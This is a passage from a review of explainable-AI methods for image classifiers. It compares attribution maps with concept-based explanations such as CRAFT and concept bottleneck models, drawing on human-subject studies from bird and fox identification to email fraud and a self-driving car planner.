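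No map helped in the third task, where a network often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues found that a map's faithfulness, measured by how far the class score falls when the most important pixels are deleted, didn't predict its usefulness, and some of the most faithful maps were among the least useful. Maps tended to help less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, and this similarity was a better predictor than faithfulness. A map can highlight the ears of both foxes without showing what about the ears matters. Colin and colleagues conclude that people sometimes need to know what the network is responding to, as well as where it is in the image. The evidence is only suggestive, because the three tasks differ in many other ways.

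### The same task with concepts

The experiments in *CRAFT* (2022) gave people the "what". Like ACE, CRAFT finds concepts in a trained network, one class at a time. It cuts images into crops, records each crop's activations at one layer as a row of a table A, and approximates the table by

A ≈ UWᵀ

where U and W contain no negative numbers. Each column of W is the direction of one concept, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one crop. If a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT takes the tenth of the images where it is strongest and repeats the factorisation at an earlier layer.

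To measure a concept's importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of every concept by its own random number m between 0 and 1, and passes the rebuilt activations through the rest of the network. With Y for the resulting class score, the importance of concept i is

S_i = E[Var(Y | every m except m_i)] / Var(Y)

This is the share of the score's variation that would remain if only concept i still varied. In the earlier example, the zebra score was 0.01a₁ + 10a₂, and TCAV gave stripes the maximum score of 1. This measure gives stripes about a millionth when both activations are 1. CRAFT also traces each concept back to the pixels to make a concept map.

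The table gives utility scores, with 1 meaning no better than seeing the predictions alone.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
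| CRAFT, concepts without maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts with maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

With images of huskies and wolves, people who saw CRAFT's concepts and maps predicted the network's answer 94.5 per cent of the time, 12 percentage points more than people who saw Grad-CAM maps. People who saw the concepts without maps did only slightly better than the Grad-CAM group, so most of the advantage came from seeing both. With images of leaves, CRAFT's lead was too small to be strong evidence of a benefit, given the size of the groups.

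The comparison is weakened because participants were not randomly assigned to concepts or attribution maps. The attribution scores match those of Colin and colleagues down to the decimals, so *CRAFT* evidently reused them. The people who saw concepts, 22 to 32 per group, were recruited separately.

The fox results also count against the idea that people failed on that task only because they weren't told what the network saw. People who saw CRAFT's explanations were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who saw none. Perhaps the concepts missed the relevant difference. It's also possible that the network's confusion about foxes follows no rule simple enough to learn from 15 pictures, whereas the background rule for huskies was about as simple as such a rule can be. If so, no explanation of this kind would help with the foxes.

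### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

People who use a classifier usually want to know whether to believe a particular prediction. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies of 50 people each on this question in *HIVE*. They compared Grad-CAM, BagNet's own maps, and two models that explain by example, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree is a decision tree that checks at each branch whether some image patch resembles a prototype.

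In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes, with the class names hidden, and chose the class they thought was correct, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The table shows percentages for bird photographs. The last column covers only photographs the network classified correctly.

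| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right class chosen from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions, whichever explanation they saw. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions, but the studies had no group without explanations, so they can't show that explanations raised this belief. (Such a group would have had nothing to judge by, because the class names were hidden.) The gap between the first two columns is more informative, because it shows how well people separated right predictions from wrong ones. It is 20 points for ProtoPNet and 5 for Grad-CAM, so the prototypes helped people more in this task.

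When people had to choose the correct class from four, they did best with Grad-CAM, but only on photographs that the network had classified correctly. On misclassified photographs, they found the correct class 26.4 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM, about the same as guessing, and 32.0 per cent of the time with BagNet. Grad-CAM therefore doesn't help people much in catching the network's errors.

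BagNet's result is surprising because its maps had the best average score on FunnyBirds. BagNet predicts the class whose map has the most evidence in total, so people only had to pick the reddest of four maps to find its prediction. They did so for 50.4 per cent of the photographs BagNet had classified correctly, so even a map that is an exact account of the computation can be hard to read by eye.

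*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE treats prototype models unfairly because it asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, sorts the prototypes by class and hides their activations, which many of these models use to reach a prediction. This may have hurt ProtoPNet's results. But showing everything would give people a lot to take in, since a full ProtoPNet explanation has ten prototypes for one class, each with a source image, a map, a score and a weight. Kim and colleagues simplified the display after pilot studies.

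Participants also said how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. Many recent concept models give up less accuracy than that. But participants answered after a task in which the explanations had often failed them, so the figures measure how much people like explanations, not how much they benefit from them.

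### Finding a shortcut nobody mentioned

Developers often recommend explanations for detecting when a network relies on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's tag on an x-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with planted cues: a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They called a network faulty if adding the cue to an image switched its prediction to the cue's class more than 85 per cent of the time, and sound if this happened no more than 10 per cent of the time.

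They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some were warned about possible irrelevant cues. The explanations were SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or a list of the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and a control group saw only predictions. The table gives median ratings from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

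| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty model. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have raised some doubt, but a rating of 3 wouldn't keep people from using the model. Only people who saw TCAV explanations along with the warning rejected it.

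One reason may be that the faulty network's maps resembled those of a sound network. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog photographs with a tag, the faulty network's maps scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the method. The maps of a sound network, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.73 and 0.81. Someone who sees a bright tag on such a map therefore can't tell whether the network uses it. TCAV gave no such false alarms, but it missed the blurred background even when the researchers tested for it specifically.

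TCAV also can reveal a cue only if the user thinks to test for it. When the test covered only ordinary concepts, the scores of faulty and sound networks looked alike. Similarly, if "hospital tag" isn't on a concept bottleneck's fixed list, no activation or class weight can show it by name. A model that learns its concepts could include the tag, as DDxBasis did with the green dot on melanomas, but a person would still have to notice it among the other concepts.

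Colin and colleagues describe an experiment by Sixt and colleagues in which people looked for the features that biased a network trained on artificial images. Neither concept explanations nor counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change to alter the prediction, helped more than no explanation. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task.

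### How many concepts people can use

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave 125 people explanations that were weighted sums of concepts. One example explains the prediction "bedroom" with 37 concepts, starting with weights of +4.2 for a bed and −1.5 for a coffee table. To use such a sum, a person has to check which of the concepts are in the picture.

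With eight concepts, people recognised 71.7 per cent of those present in an image. With 32, they recognised 56.8 per cent, and most preferred not to see more than 32. QPM's five concepts per class and the 21 that UCBM uses for an average ImageNet photograph are within that limit, but the 81 that UCBM uses for a bird exceed it.

Even short explanations helped little. People who saw eight concepts predicted the model's output correctly 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.0 per cent for people who saw example images. Individual scores varied by 24 to 30 points around these averages, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

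Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the concepts in an explanation depend on which labelled images are used to produce it. For the same network, the explanation of "hockey arena" used grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one set of images, but "plaything" and "road" with another. The concepts were often harder for a network to learn than the class they were supposed to explain, as with "toilet" and "bathtub" for "bathroom", which makes it doubtful that the network used the concepts to recognise the class. These explanations were post hoc, whereas a concept bottleneck model's prediction is computed from its concepts.

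### Deciding with a concept bottleneck model

Bogani and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a concept bottleneck model helps people decide. In one study, 363 people classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate. Most people have seen suspicious emails, but concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone" are partly a matter of opinion. In the other study, 342 people classified photographs as one of two similar sparrows, Le Conte's or Savannah. The birds were unfamiliar, though anyone can check a concept such as whether the chest is striped. They chose photographs in which all the concepts were visible and verified the labels by hand, which avoids the errors that arise when CUB's species-level labels are applied to individual photographs.

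Each person classified ten items with one of four levels of support: none, the model's predicted label, the label plus six concepts marked as detected or not, or the same display with concepts they could switch on and off. The model was right on eight of the ten items. Nobody learned during the task whether their answers were correct.

| Support | Emails, accuracy | Sparrows, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
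| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For sparrows, both groups with concepts did significantly better than people without support, while the label-only group did not. However, a direct comparison showed no significant difference between the concept groups and the label-only group. The best-supported groups were only about three percentage points more accurate than the model alone, which scored 80 per cent on these items.

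Concepts made more difference when the model was wrong. On emails the model had misclassified, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the label. These emails were a fifth of the total, so the gain adds less than three percentage points to overall accuracy, which is too little for the study to detect. Showing concepts might still be worthwhile in a fraud filter that makes rare but costly mistakes.

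People changed a concept more often when the model had it wrong. With sparrows, they changed 33 per cent of the wrong concepts and 5 per cent of the right ones; with emails, they changed 22 and 9 per cent respectively. They left most of the model's mistakes in place, so the gains reported for simulated experts, who never make a mistake, are probably well above what users like these would achieve.

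About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raised the editable group's accuracy on sparrows to 86 per cent, which was barely significantly higher than the label-only group's (p = 0.049). But after this exclusion, the comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups. People who choose to edit may be more careful in general, and nobody could remove the equally careless people from the label-only group. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference with emails, so self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole effect. This supports their case only slightly, since careful people may have had less to gain from the vaguer email concepts.

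The sparrow study also lost 38 per cent of its participants, mostly because they failed attention checks, and most of those who failed them were in the group without support. To keep the groups balanced, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400 participants. The results were the same when they analysed only those 400. The people who remained in the group without support may have been unusually attentive, which would make the benefit of support look smaller than it was.

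Showing concepts didn't change people's overall trust in the model, but in both studies, people who had edited concepts agreed less that the system could outperform a novice. This may be a healthy reaction, since they had seen it get simple features wrong. With sparrows, people with editable concepts were more confident in their answers than people without support.

Bogani and colleagues discuss two earlier studies with much smaller groups. Das and colleagues (2023) found that concept explanations improved people's play in two games, with 15 people per group. They measured play before and after the explanations, so the result is better evidence about concepts as teaching material than as help with a decision. Furby and colleagues (2025) let people edit concepts in a version of blackjack, with 13 people per group, and found some benefit, mainly when the model was inaccurate. They also tested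 people with dermatology expertise on a realistic task, but had no comparison group without concepts, so the effect of the concepts is unknown.

### Concepts in a self-driving car

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, tested concept explanations in a car rather than in a browser. *Nature* published the study in 2026. Their module, CW-Net, sits inside the planner, the network that chooses the car's path. It turns the planner's internal activations into concepts such as "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner has to choose a path based on these concepts. The researchers named the concepts in advance and, according to MIT News, trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes with labelled concepts. CW-Net is therefore an annotated bottleneck model, not one that discovers its concepts.

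The team installed CW-Net in a robotaxi made by the company Motional and tested it on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel. The car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The researchers ruled this out by removing the cone, after which the car still stopped. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports that the display showed the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" although no vehicle was there, and this concept explained the stops better than the cone did.

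The other case Tomov describes is more impressive. The car correctly stopped for a cyclist, but the concepts indicated that the planner wasn't responding to the cyclist. Later analysis showed that a backup safety system had applied the brakes, which nobody could have discovered by watching the car. The driver became more cautious around cyclists after seeing the display.

A few cases can't show how often such a display would mislead a driver. MIT News reports that larger online simulation studies, based on real driving situations in Las Vegas, found that explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what a car would do. Neither MIT News nor Tomov mentions a group that saw attribution maps.

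Tomov, who works for Motional and is one of the study's leaders, calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the planner acts only on the concepts. That describes the step from concepts to driving, but leakage is still possible, so the planner could respond to more than the display shows. Tomov says CW-Net's driving performance differs from that of leading driving algorithms by less than 1 per cent, but this comparison doesn't test whether the concepts match their names.

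### Choosing between them, and the missing comparisons

Attribution maps helped people most when the explanation was a location in the image, such as the snow behind a husky. They helped little when two classes differed in a detail of the same body part. Because the maps don't need a list of concepts, they can highlight features nobody anticipated, but a highlighted tag in an image doesn't prove that the network uses it.

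Concept explanations suit questions about properties, such as whether the model found a striped chest and what it would predict if it had. A person can check the concepts it found against the photograph and edit them to see how the prediction changes. Attribution maps don't allow this. The 13-point gain on misclassified emails is the best evidence so far that checking and editing concepts can protect people from a model's errors. Neither concept explanations nor attribution maps have helped people understand why a network confuses two foxes.

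The direct comparisons asked people to predict a network's output, judge its predictions or find planted cues, and most of them compared different networks or separately recruited groups. None of these studies randomly assigned people to see either an attribution map or the concepts of the same bottleneck model while making the same decision. Adding a group that saw Grad-CAM maps to the sparrow study would have provided this comparison.

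None of these studies tested a decision made with learned concepts, such as those of BotCL or AnyBottle, where a person has to work out what a concept means before checking it. They also didn't give anyone a table of class weights for the whole dataset and ask them to find a shortcut in it, although a readable table of these weights is one of the main reasons for building the models.
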